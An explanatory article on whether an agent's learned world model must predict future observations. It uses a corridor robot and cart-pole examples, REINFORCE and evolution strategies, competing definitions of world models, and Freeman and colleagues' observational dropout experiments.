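# Must a Learned World Model Be a Forward Predictor?

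## What a world model is and what it means for one to predict

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a part of an agent, or information held in it, that represents how the agent's environment behaves. An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a game-playing program or a robot. Engineers usually build a world model as a predictor that takes the present situation and a proposed action and outputs what comes next. Other agents are rewarded only for succeeding at a task, and if they form a world model, it is because the model helps them earn reward. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from reward, have used both experiments and proofs to study whether such a model must still predict what the agent will observe next.

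The question is clearest when an agent has to act without being able to see. Take a small robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a charging dock in cell 5. Its camera reads the number painted on the floor, but the lights fail at random, leaving the picture black. The robot can press left, press right, or try to plug itself in. Trying to plug in ends the attempt and earns a reward of 1 at the dock and 0 anywhere else. The task is trivial with the lights on, but in the dark the robot needs some internal substitute for the missing picture. This could be a prediction of the number the camera would have shown, or something much simpler, such as a count of presses since the lights went out.

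### States, policies and values in the corridor

The state of an environment is whatever affects what happens next, which in this example is the cell the robot is in. The observation is what the agent receives, here a number or a black picture. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the interaction as a loop. The agent passes its internal state to its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The environment responds with a new observation, which the agent uses to update its internal state.

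The transition function, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so a press moves the robot one cell nine times in ten on average and otherwise leaves it in place. A press against an end wall does nothing. From cell 3, the action "right" therefore leads to cell 4 with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in cell 3 with probability 0.1.

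A value function gives the total future reward expected from a state under a given policy. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot, with the lights on, presses right until it reaches cell 5 and then plugs in. Cell 5 has a value of 1, cell 4 a value of 0.89 and cell 3 a value of 0.79. On a floor with perfect grip, the last two would be 0.90 and 0.81, so the values partly reflect how slippery the floor is.

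When the lights fail, the robot's observation no longer reveals the full state, a condition called partial observability. A policy that uses only the current image cannot work, because the image is black both in cell 3 and at the dock. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman et al., 2015) handles partial observability by making the policy a function of the whole history of observations, which a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) can summarise.

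With the transition function, one can work out what the robot should do when it can't see. Suppose the lights go out while the robot is in cell 3 and stay off. After two presses to the right, it is in cell 5 with probability 0.81, in cell 4 with probability 0.18 and still in cell 3 with probability 0.01. Plugging in then has an expected discounted value of 0.66. A third press raises the chance of being at the dock to 97% and the plan's value to 0.71. A fourth lowers the value to 0.65 because the added certainty doesn't make up for the delay, so the best plan is to press right three times and then plug in. Such calculations rarely scale. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem of computing these probabilities, and the best policy given them, as wildly intractable, so in practice agents have to learn.

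### Learning from reward alone

Model-based methods use a transition function and a reward function, either learned or supplied by the designer, to plan or to improve a policy. Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. These labels describe how a network is trained and don't specify what it contains after training. The two categories can also overlap. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) points out that a model network and a controller network can be treated as one large policy and trained together with model-free methods.

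Policy gradients are the model-free family that matters most here. They adjust a policy's parameters in the direction estimated to raise expected reward. The basic version, REINFORCE, goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It needs a policy that chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable numbers θ. The agent plays through one episode, and someone adds up the discounted reward, R. Then the parameters change by this rule:

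θ ← θ + η · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes that action more probable, and η is a small step size. Each update makes every action in a rewarding episode more likely, in proportion to the reward, and learning a policy takes thousands of updates. Suppose that in cell 4 the robot chooses between left and right with even odds, set by a single parameter passed through the logistic function. It goes right, the wheels grip, it plugs in, and the discounted reward is 0.9. With η at 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, and the probability of "right" goes from 50% to about 51.1%.

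The slip probability does not appear in that calculation, and the derivation shows why. Ma's Stanford lecture notes, *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, start from the probability of an entire episode, which is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms vanish when this sum is differentiated with respect to θ, because only the policy's terms depend on θ. The robot has to experience slips, since they affect how much reward it collects, but the algorithm never estimates how often they occur. Williams called his algorithms simple but suggested that "non-model-based" might be a more informative word.

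OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* describes two standard refinements. The first is to credit an action only for rewards that come after it. The second is to subtract a baseline from the reward, which leaves the average update unchanged. The usual baseline is an estimate of the value function, which makes the updates less noisy. An agent trained this way therefore often learns a table or network of values as well as a policy, and the corridor example showed that values contain some information about the floor.

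Under partial observability the rule stays the same, with the history in place of the state. θ now includes the parameters of everything that turns the history into an action. If the robot has a module that supplies a cell number whenever the picture is black, REINFORCE adjusts that module too, in whatever direction raises reward, without ever comparing its output with the number on the floor. Freeman and colleagues built agents this way using observational dropout, in which the agent trains by seeing the real environment only at random steps and its own model's output at all others.

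### Learning by prediction

The ordinary way to obtain a forward predictor is quite different. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lays it out as supervised learning on recorded transitions. Each record holds the history so far, the action taken and the observation that followed. The model receives the history and the action as input and outputs a probability for each possible next observation. Training maximises

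Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

over all the records, where hₜ is the history, aₜ the action and oₜ₊₁ the observation that came next. The negative of this sum is the prediction loss.

In a hypothetical set of a thousand recorded presses to the right from cell 3 with the lights on, the camera next showed a 4 in 900 cases and a 3 again in 100. A model that gives the two outcomes even odds has an average loss of 0.69 per record. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.33, when the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which are the true transition probabilities. Some designers prefer a model that outputs a single guess, and train it to minimise squared error. On these records it would output the average, 3.9, which is not a cell. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in their survey, *World Models*, that deterministic models may blur futures that are truly uncertain.

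The prediction loss doesn't depend on reward, so a bad move, such as pressing left in cell 2, counts as much as the last press before the dock. In REINFORCE, the reward sets the size of every update, and the next observation is never a target.

Low loss on single steps also does not determine how well a model predicts when it receives no new observations and has to use its own last output as its next input. A model that always predicts the most likely next cell is right 90% of the time after one press. After two presses from cell 3, it predicts cell 5, but the robot is there only 81% of the time.

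### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a world model must predict can mean at least three things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

- *The training claim*: someone trained the model on a prediction loss.
- *The accuracy claim*: when one runs the model on a current observation and an action, it outputs the next observation accurately.
- *The recovery claim*: some procedure, applied to the agent from outside, yields the environment's dynamics.

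In the corridor, each of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. An example where only the training claim holds comes from Zhu. Many recent systems predict a compressed internal code of the next observation instead of the observation itself, and learn the code and the predictor together. Training can then produce a code that is the same constant for every history. The predictor outputs that constant and the loss is zero, but the model is useless. A robot with this model would have the same code in cell 1 as at the dock. The model would not output a cell number, and nobody could extract the odds of a slip from it.

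Now suppose an engineer writes the robot's module by hand, without training it on anything. It adds one to the cell number after each press to the right, subtracts one after each press to the left, and stops at the walls. Run for one step away from the walls, it gives the correct next number nine times in ten, and no single guess can do better. But the same rule would also give the best guess on a floor where the wheels slip once in fifty presses, so the transition probabilities cannot be recovered from it. If a module gave exact probabilities for every state and action, it would be the transition function, and there would be nothing left to recover. But a model can be accurate without the probabilities being recoverable from it when it outputs only a best guess, or when it is tested only in the situations the agent happens to visit.

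A robot trained by reward, with no module for filling in pictures, illustrates the recovery claim. In the dark it counts its presses. After the lights fail in cell 3, it presses right three times and plugs in. None of its outputs can be compared with the next observation. But three presses is the best plan only if the wheels slip on between 6% and 23% of presses. Anyone who knows the rewards and the discount, and who trusts that the robot's plan is the best one, can infer that range from its behaviour. If training also left behind an accurate table of values, they can infer the exact slip rate. The value of cell 4 must equal 0.9 times the average of the values of cells 5 and 4, weighted by the chances of gripping and slipping. If cell 5 has a value of 1 and cell 4 has a value of 0.89, the chance of gripping must be 0.9.

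The counter also supports a better plan, worth 0.71. A robot that used the engineer's module and plugged in as soon as the module output 5 would do so after two presses, and that plan is worth 0.66. A policy could learn to correct for the module's overly optimistic predictions, but the best single guess about the next observation isn't necessarily the most useful thing for the robot to have in the dark.

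Published results bear on different claims. Freeman and colleagues designed their experiment so that the training claim was false, then examined how far the accuracy claim still held. The theorem that general agents contain world models is about recovery.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. In their survey, Zidan and colleagues report that in model-based reinforcement learning the term often means only a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Their own definition has three requirements: the model must condition on actions, be able to run repeatedly on its own output to generate whole trajectories, and make predictions that serve some decision. They trace the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Under their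 definition, a world model must predict, but it need not predict observations. It may predict in a compressed internal space, and a decoder that turns the result back into pictures is optional.

Zhu defines a world model much more broadly, as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Under this definition, dynamics models are one important class among several.

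The most explicit break with prediction comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They do not require any ability to simulate the results of actions. It is enough for a network to represent the current state of the world in a nontrivial way. Their definition treats a network as two stages, one that turns input into internal activations and another that turns activations into output. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear one, maps the activations to a simplified description of the world:

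g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the world, α is the process that produces observations from it, f₁ is the network's first stage, and φ maps the world directly to its simplified description. In the robot example, φ(w) is the cell number, and g is a probe, a small classifier trained to read that number from the activations.

Li and colleagues spend much of their paper on further conditions, without which the definition would be nearly empty. A world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could obtain the same description directly from the input. Suppose the input to the corridor robot's network includes the last cell seen and a record of the presses since. A linear function that adds the right presses to that cell number and subtracts the left ones already gives a fair estimate of the current cell, so finding the cell number in the activations with a probe would prove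 little about the network. A model is *emergent* if its content cannot be read just as simply from the output. The robot's model meets this condition because the robot presses right in each of cells 1 to 4, so the output doesn't show which of them it is in. A model is *causal* if the output depends on it. One can test this by setting the activations to their pattern for cell 5 while the robot stands in cell 3 and checking whether it tries to plug in.

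Each of these two definitions, this one and the narrow one, accepts systems that the other rejects. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they decline to say that it has a model of the game. A robot whose activations encode its current cell but that cannot produce the next one would meet their definition and fail the survey's test. Li and colleagues call the term "world model" "overloaded" and note that some well-known networks published under that name need not contain one in their sense.

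In the broad usage, a world model is anything in the agent that stands for how the environment behaves. This keeps the question open to evidence, because something can count as a world model before anyone has established whether it predicts. It also limits what probing can show. Li and colleagues leave the modelling of actions and their effects to future work, so a robot could pass all their tests before anyone had checked whether something inside it computes the step from cell 3 to cell 4.

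## The case for prediction, and a wrong model that still balances a pole

The argument for training a world model to predict has three premises. First, an agent has to know what its actions lead to in order to act well. Second, knowing an action's results means being able to predict them. Third, designers should train the abilities an agent needs directly, not wait for them to appear as by-products. Anyone who accepts all three will want a forward predictor trained on a prediction loss.

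### Why engineers train models to predict

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the modern idea of a world model to him. An organism with such a model can try out an action internally, predict the result and pick a better action before moving. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture turned this into a reinforcement learning method in 1990. A Dyna agent acts, learns a model from what happened and plans with the model, all in one loop.

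Planning is the most obvious practical benefit. Someone who knows the slip probability in the corridor can compare two, three and four presses without moving the robot. A model can also serve more than one task. If the owner moves the charging dock from cell 5 to cell 1, the floor is as slippery as before, so the old transition function still holds and only the plan has to change. A policy trained with REINFORCE to press right would have to be retrained on new episodes. Zhu similarly argues that agents working in many homes and offices need reusable knowledge of objects and physics, because learning each job from scratch by trial and error may be impractical. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that access to an agent's model helps people predict the agent's behavior where safety matters.

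Prediction also supplies far more feedback than reward does. The corridor robot gets one reward per attempt, but every press with the lights on produces a new number to compare with the model's prediction. The gap is much wider in longer tasks. In the video game Minecraft, an experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. An agent rewarded only for finding a diamond would get one signal in that time, while a predictor would get one per frame.

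None of this shows that an agent must have an explicit predictor. Zhu grants that an agent can learn a policy without explicitly modelling the world, though the policy often has to capture the relevant dynamics implicitly to make good decisions. The Shanghai team wants a model first to understand a situation by identifying its hidden state and causes, and values prediction mainly as a way to test and refine that understanding.

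### An agent that practises inside its own predictions

The Dreamer agents are among the best-known examples of explicit prediction. Each learns a predictive model and then improves its policy on experience the model generates. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the newest version listed on Hafner's website at the end of November 2026. The agent had to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game until the final test.

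Training had three phases. First, one network learned to compress video frames into short codes, and a second learned to predict the next frame's codes from the earlier codes and the player's actions. At 20 frames a second, the recordings contain about 183 million frames. Next, the second network learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards on 20 tasks, such as crafting a particular tool. In the last phase, it generated imaginary play from its predictions, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to collect more of the predicted reward. This phase changed only the policy and value outputs, so training on imagined reward could not distort the part that predicts the world.

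Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes in new random worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had obtained diamonds. A rival agent started from Google's Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, and learned to imitate the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

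Human players attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. But the model takes into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

This is strong evidence that training a predictor works. An imitation policy also did better when it started from Dreamer's video model than when it started from Gemma 3, which suggests that a network learns things useful for choosing actions when it learns to predict frames. But the agents compared with Dreamer all learned by imitation, and none had a world model that learned from reward, so the results don't show that a model has to learn by predicting.

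### The case against

One familiar objection is that prediction errors compound when a model runs on its own output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard bound on the damage. Suppose the model errs by at most ε on any single step, and an error already present can grow by at most a factor L per step. After H steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

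With ε at 0.01 and L at 1.2, the limit is 0.26 after 10 steps and 11.8 after 30. If L is 0.8, old errors shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds 0.05. The objection is therefore strongest for unstable systems, such as a pole standing on end. Planning can increase the error, because a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find cases where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

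*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth in simulated worlds with no randomness and no hidden information. Four kinds of model were each given ten true states and then predicted the next 90 steps on their own. One model, which computes each state only from the state before, started with a low error that then grew exponentially. An error that grows exponentially can still stay small if it starts small enough. On a task with a rotating body, the same model's mean squared error over the 90 steps was about 0.0000001, against 0.0012 for the next best model.

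Engineers can also slow the growth of compounding error. Hafner and colleagues add a little noise to the past frames that Dreamer 4 receives, so that it tolerates small flaws in its own output. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a study of robot policies that practise inside a learned model, found that longer imagined sequences produced better policies within the range it tested. It suggests that longer sequences reach success more often, and so give the policy more reward to learn from. Compounding error still limits how far ahead a predictor is useful, but the useful range can be long.

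A second complaint is that a prediction loss counts everything in the observation, whether or not it matters to the task. If the painted number fills 1% of the corridor robot's camera image, a model that draws the walls perfectly and the number wrongly still gets 99% of the pixels right. The Shanghai team attribute the best-known version of this objection to Yann LeCun, who holds that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant details of light and texture. The Zenke Lab's announcement *New paper: Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports a related problem in Dreamer-type agents, which can concentrate on visually rich details that don't help with the task.

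LeCun and the Zenke Lab both respond by predicting a compressed code without reconstructing the image. However, according to the Zenke Lab, earlier agents of this kind consistently did worse on hard benchmarks. The Shanghai team add that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a code has lost. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, goes further and predicts only the quantities its planner uses. So the complaint about irrelevant detail applies much more to predicting observations than to prediction in general.

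The objection from evolution challenges the premise about direct training. Freeman and colleagues point out that every natural world model they know of, such as a brain, arose under competing pressures for survival, not through training on a prediction loss. If selection for survival can produce useful models, selection for reward might do so too. The analogy is limited because evolution is slow, as Freeman and colleagues say themselves, and an engineer may have good reason to take a shortcut. The way evolution selected brains also doesn't settle how an animal learns during its life. Zidan and colleagues connect world models with predictive coding, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own input and learns from the errors. Freeman and colleagues themselves conclude that prediction can emerge as a side effect when it is useful.

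### Using the world in place of a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected much more of the argument. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), as Richens and colleagues summarise it, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by continually perceiving and acting, without learning an explicit representation of their surroundings. He had already argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that the world is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so a robot can look things up in it. The trick, he wrote, is "to sense it appropriately and often enough."

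His robot Allen worked this way. Its lowest layer of control treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance. Allen added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then move off without hitting anything. This layer had no map and didn't compute where the person would be a second later.

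Richens and colleagues think that later model-free agents, which now handle a wide range of tasks, have largely confirmed Brooks's view. But they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn world models implicitly. If so, the agents support Brooks less than they seem to. His proposal also includes the condition that the agent can sense the world adequately, which a robot in a dark corridor can't do, however good its policy.

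### A controller for the wrong pole

Allen shows that a robot can do a simple job with no model. Freeman and colleagues constructed a stranger case, in which an engineer uses a badly wrong model and still succeeds. Their task, balance cart-pole, is an old exercise in control theory. A cart on a track carries a hinged pole that starts close to upright, and the controller has to keep it there by pushing the cart.

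The full equations of motion are complicated. For a light pole that stays near the vertical and moves slowly, they reduce to

x″ = ax + bu

Here x is the angle between the pole and the vertical, x″ is the acceleration of that angle, and u is the push on the cart. The number a equals gravity divided by the length of the pole. It is positive because gravity pulls a leaning pole further over, and it is larger for short poles, which fall faster. The number b gives the effect of a push, and it gets smaller as the cart gets heavier or the pole longer. A world model for this task consists of values for a and b. If both are right, the model can predict the pole's motion for any series of pushes, as long as the pole stays near the vertical.

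The controller follows a simple rule:

u = −kx − dx′

where x′ is the speed at which the angle is changing. The gain k sets how hard the controller pushes against the lean, and d sets how hard it pushes against the motion. Putting this rule into the equation for the pole gives

x″ + bd·x′ + (bk − a)·x = 0

The solutions combine terms of the form e^(λt), where λ solves λ² + bdλ + (bk − a) = 0. The pole returns to the vertical if both values of λ have negative real parts, because every term then decays to zero. This happens exactly when bd is positive, so that the pushes damp the motion, and bk is greater than a, so that they outweigh gravity.

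Suppose an engineer believes that a is 15 and b is 1, and chooses the gains k = 20 and d = 4. In the engineer's model, bd is 4 and bk exceeds a by 5, so the pole settles. The real pole may differ from the model. The table shows what happens when the same gains are used on several poles.

| True a | True b | Solutions for λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, as in the model | 1 | −2 ± i | The pole settles |
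| 10 | 1 | −2 ± 2.4i | The pole settles at the same rate, with quicker swings |
| 25 | 1 | 1 and −5 | The pole falls |
| 10 | −1 | 7.8 and −3.8 | The pole falls faster than it would with no controller |

The controller balances the pole with a = 10 even though the model predicts that pole's motion poorly. With gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, the real pole is 98 centimetres long and the one in the engineer's model is 65. If the real pole starts at rest half a degree from the vertical and nobody pushes the cart, it leans by 5.9 degrees after one second, but the model predicts 12.0 degrees.

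The error in a could be far larger without the pole falling. With b at 1, these gains balance any pole whose a is below 20. An engineer who always set k to 5 more than the supposed a could believe that a was 100 and still balance the real pole, provided the motor could push hard enough and without delay. Underestimating a is more dangerous. An engineer who believed that a was 4 would choose k = 9, and the real pole would fall.

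Freeman and colleagues take the idea further by using a random model of the pole. The model is a grid of four numbers, drawn from a bell curve, that give the rates of change of the pole's angle and of its angular speed. In such a model, the angle may not even change at the rate given by its own speed. The researchers find gains that stabilise this random system, then apply the same gains to the real pole, with gravity, length and mass all of ordinary size. These gains have a nonzero probability of balancing it. Freeman and colleagues call the search efficient but give no success rate.

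Their random models still get some things right. The randomness covers how the pole moves by itself. The push enters every model in the same place and with the same sign as in the real system, so it cannot work backwards, as it does in the last row of the table. The models are also linear and have the right number of variables. Freeman and colleagues conclude that a model can be wrong so long as it is wrong in the right way, and they call the strategy highly biased towards this kind of problem.

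### What the wrong model leaves standing

This example contradicts the premise that knowing the consequences of an action requires being able to predict them. The engineer's model of the pole is wrong, but the engineer correctly knows that pushing against the lean brings the pole back and that a gain of 20 is enough. Those facts hold for every pole with b = 1 and a below 20, so they don't determine how any one of those poles will move, and the controller works without that information. For the same reason, an observer who knew only the gains, and that they worked, could infer that b is positive and a is less than 20b, but could not recover either number.

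Acting well still requires knowing some facts about what actions lead to, though not all of them. The engineer must know which way a push moves the pole and must not underestimate gravity's pull too badly. A harder task may require more such facts. Freeman and colleagues admit that most real environments are not this simple, and that most problems allow far less freedom in choosing a working controller. For instance, no controller of the form u = −kx − dx′ can swing the pole up from a hanging position.

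The example doesn't contradict the advice to train needed abilities directly, because that advice applies only once someone has shown that the agent needs the ability, and balancing a pole doesn't require accurate prediction. The example also doesn't refute the practical benefits of prediction. The model with a = 15 is good enough for choosing gains, but an engineer who used it to calculate how long an unattended pole takes to fall would get the wrong answer.

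Unlike the robot in the dark, the controller also receives the pole's true angle and speed at every moment, which meets Brooks's condition of sensing the world often enough. The engineer uses the model once, to choose the gains, and the running controller never uses it, so the model's errors cannot compound.

The controller with the wrong model fails to balance the pole if the measurements are cut off. Suppose the pole with a = 10 starts at rest half a degree from the vertical, and from then on the controller, with the same gains as before, receives only the angle and speed that the model with a = 15 predicts. The model's value for gravity's pull is too high, so the controller pushes too hard. After one second the model's pole is 0.15 degrees from the vertical and settling, while the real one has swung past upright and leans 2.2 degrees the other way. Half a second later the real pole leans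 by nearly 12 degrees. With the correct a in the model, the predicted and real poles would have moved together and settled.

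## Training with most observations withheld: the cart-pole experiments

The balancing controller began to fail within two seconds after a wrong model's output replaced its measurements. Freeman and colleagues gave agents a milder version of this problem. Each agent occasionally observed the real environment and relied on its own model the rest of the time, and reward was the model's only training signal. Their cart-pole experiments tested whether a model trained this way learns to predict how the pole moves.

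### How observational dropout works

Observational dropout turns an ordinary environment into one whose state has a real part and an internal part. The real part changes as it would without dropout. The policy receives only the internal part, which is either a copy of the real state or something the agent's model generated. Both have the same format, and the policy gets no signal showing which one it has received.

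At each step the policy chooses an action a, and the environment moves from its real state s to a new one, s′. A random draw then settles what happens to the internal state ŝ:

ŝ′ = s′ with probability p

ŝ′ = M(ŝ, a) with probability 1 − p

Here M is the agent's world model and p is the peek probability. The model's input is the internal state, so only its first output after a look is based directly on a real observation. Each later output is based on the one before, and errors can build up until another look replaces the internal state with a real observation. The inequality in the published paper's formula is reversed and would give the agent a real observation with probability 1 − p. The paper's text and the conference poster by Freeman and colleagues both give the probability as p.

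To illustrate the procedure with the corridor robot, suppose its model is the engineer's module, which adds one to the cell number after each press to the right. The robot's policy is to press right until the number it receives is 5 and then plug in. The table shows one six-step episode, starting in cell 1.

| Step | Real cell | Look? | Number the policy receives | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
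| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | Right | The wheels grip |
| 2 | 2 | No | 2 | Right | The wheels slip |
| 3 | 2 | No | 3 | Right | The wheels grip |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | 3 | Right | The wheels grip |
| 5 | 4 | No | 4 | Right | The wheels grip |
| 6 | 5 | No | 5 | Plug in | Reward of 1 |

The slip at step 2 makes the internal number at step 3 one too high, and the look at step 4 corrects it. Without that look, the module would have output 4 and then 5, and the robot would have tried to plug in at step 5, one cell short of the dock, and earned nothing.

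Reward always depends on the real state, so a module helps only if its outputs lead the policy to actions that work in the real corridor. The wrong number at step 3 matters only if it reduces the robot's reward. If reward depended on the internal state instead, training would favour a module that always output 5, since the robot could then collect its reward without moving.

### An optimiser that varies parameters instead of actions

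The parameters of the model and the policy form a single list of numbers, w, and training adjusts the whole list to raise reward. Freeman and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning method could do this. They chose population-based REINFORCE for its simplicity and its record on other tasks.

The population-based version of REINFORCE moves the randomness from the actions to the parameters. The optimiser draws many slightly different versions of w, runs each one for whole episodes, and shifts later draws towards the versions that received more reward. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a close relative of this method as guessing and checking on parameters, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning guesses and checks on actions. The optimiser treats w as a list of numbers and needs no information about the network or the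 environment except the total reward each version receives.

Freeman and colleagues don't print the update and refer readers to Williams, who derived it in 1992. Each parameter w has its own bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, from which the optimiser draws values. With R for the reward a candidate earns, b for a baseline such as the recent average reward, and α for the step size, the rule is

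μ ← μ + α · average of (R − b)(w − μ)

σ ← σ + α · average of (R − b)((w − μ)² − σ²)/σ

The averages run over all the candidates in a population, as in Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018). The mean moves towards values that did better than the baseline and away from values that did worse. The standard deviation controls how widely the optimiser searches. Williams explains that it shrinks when a good value is close to the mean and grows when one is far away; bad values have the opposite effect.

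Suppose the robot's module adds an adjustable amount c to the cell number after each press to the right, and the policy plugs in once the number is at least 5. The lights fail in cell 3 and stay off. The optimiser draws two candidates for c, 0.9 and 0.5, from a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With c at 0.9, the module outputs 3.9, 4.8 and 5.7, so the robot presses three times, which is worth 0.71. With c at 0.5, it presses four times, which is worth 0.65. If the baseline is 0.68 and α is 1, the curve's mean rises to 0.606 and its standard deviation to 0.206.

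A press moves the robot 0.9 cells on average, so the update has made the module's value more accurate, using only the two rewards. But training on reward will not bring c to 0.9, because every value from two-thirds up to just below 1 leads to three presses and earns the same reward. Once nearly all the candidates fall in that range, training no longer favours 0.9 over 0.7.

Ha used the same optimiser to adjust the bodies of simulated walkers together with their policies, by including the lengths and widths of the legs in w alongside the network's parameters. A four-legged walker with an optimised body scored 5,789 on average, against 3,447 for one with the standard body. The parameters of a world model can be included in w in the same way.

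For the swing-up task, Freeman and colleagues used a population of 384 candidates, ran each one 16 times from different random starts, and averaged the rewards. They repeated this for 10,000 generations, or about 61 million episodes for one training run.

The phrase "trained with policy gradients" applies here because the method estimates the direction in which expected reward rises. As OpenAI points out, the method is REINFORCE if one treats the choice of a whole parameter list as the agent's only action. But the update assigns no credit to individual steps. If the model's output is excellent at step 12 and terrible at step 80, both affect the update only through the episode's total reward. The experiments therefore show what reward alone can do to a model when the training signal is very coarse. They don't test the effect of sending gradients from each action back through the policy into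 the model.

OpenAI warns against reading much into the word "evolution" in the name of such methods, because the mathematics has very little to do with biology. They resemble biological evolution mainly in that selection acts on the results of behaviour and never directly on the accuracy of a prediction.

### Swinging up the pole with one look in ten

Freeman and colleagues used swing-up cart-pole, in which the controller must get the pole upright before balancing it. Balancing a pole that starts upright would have been too easy a test, since even a random model can yield a controller that works. The agent earns reward for keeping the cart near the centre of the track and the pole near the vertical. It has to add energy to swing the pole up, then remove energy to hold it there, and no linear policy can do both.

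The policy was a small network with about 70 adjustable parameters. It took in five numbers, passed them through ten hidden units (the intermediate values a network computes) and output the push on the cart. The world model was another small network, which produced five numbers to stand in for the missing observation.

In this task, an average score above about 500 means the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time. Agents trained at a peek probability of 10% still solved the task, and those trained at 5% solved it about half the time.

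When 10% of observations are real, an average of nine generated observations separate one real observation from the next, and about one gap in eight lasts at least 20 steps. At 5%, the average is 19, and more than a third of gaps last that long. The pole can move a long way in such a gap while it is swinging up, so a policy that kept reacting to its last real observation would be using badly outdated information. The agents' success suggests that the models' generated observations were more useful than the last real one.

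The policy's success doesn't show what the model learned. The two trained together, so each could adapt to the other. If the model's output always placed the pole further along in its swing than it was, the policy could learn to push a little later than that output indicated. The pair would then do well even though the model's output was wrong.

### A new policy trained inside the model

To find out what the models had learned, Freeman and colleagues separated them from the policies they had trained with and trained a new policy from scratch inside each model. At each step, the new policy chose an action and the model generated the next observation from its own last output, without any observations from the original environment. They then tested the finished policy in the original simulated environment. They repeated the experiment ten times at each peek probability and scored the results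 by averaging over 100 episodes.

This test was much harder for the model because it had to generate whole episodes. During its own training, it had to fill gaps of perhaps 10 or 20 steps before a real observation corrected it. The new policy also had not been trained with the model, so the two could not have adapted to each other before the test began.

None of the transferred policies completely solved the task. Policies that scored above about 300 swung the real pole up and balanced it briefly, while those that scored lower typically kept spinning the pole or drove the cart off the screen. Models trained at low peek probabilities were more likely to produce a policy that could swing the pole up, and the best ones came from peek probabilities of about 3% to 5%.

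The most useful models came from agents that rarely saw real observations. Freeman and colleagues explain that at high peek probabilities the agent doesn't need a model to solve the task, so it never learns one. At a peek probability of 90%, the policy acts on a generated observation at only one step in ten, and nine times out of ten a real observation follows at the next step. Even a useless output therefore usually causes only one badly chosen push, which the policy can correct almost at once.

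Williams describes REINFORCE as measuring the correlation between variations in a unit's behaviour and variations in reward. If the model's outputs hardly affect the reward, candidates score about the same whether their models are good or bad. The factor R − b in the update rule then barely depends on the model's parameters, so their means drift at random.

When the peek probability is very low, though, the agent must act for long stretches on a model that is bad at the start of training, so few candidates do well enough to show which way to improve. The most useful models came from roughly the range of peek probabilities in which the agents had begun to fail at their own task. In that range, reward depended heavily on the model, but some candidates could still succeed. The poster by Freeman and colleagues lists the best peek probability as an open problem.

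#### What the models got wrong

The models made systematic mistakes. In one trained at a peek probability of 5%, the pole came to rest at a tilt. A policy trained inside it learned to swing the pole up and hold it at a lean. When Freeman and colleagues moved that policy to the real environment, it still swung the pole up, but the pole stayed up for a while and then fell. Inside some other models, even the best policy could keep the pole up only briefly.

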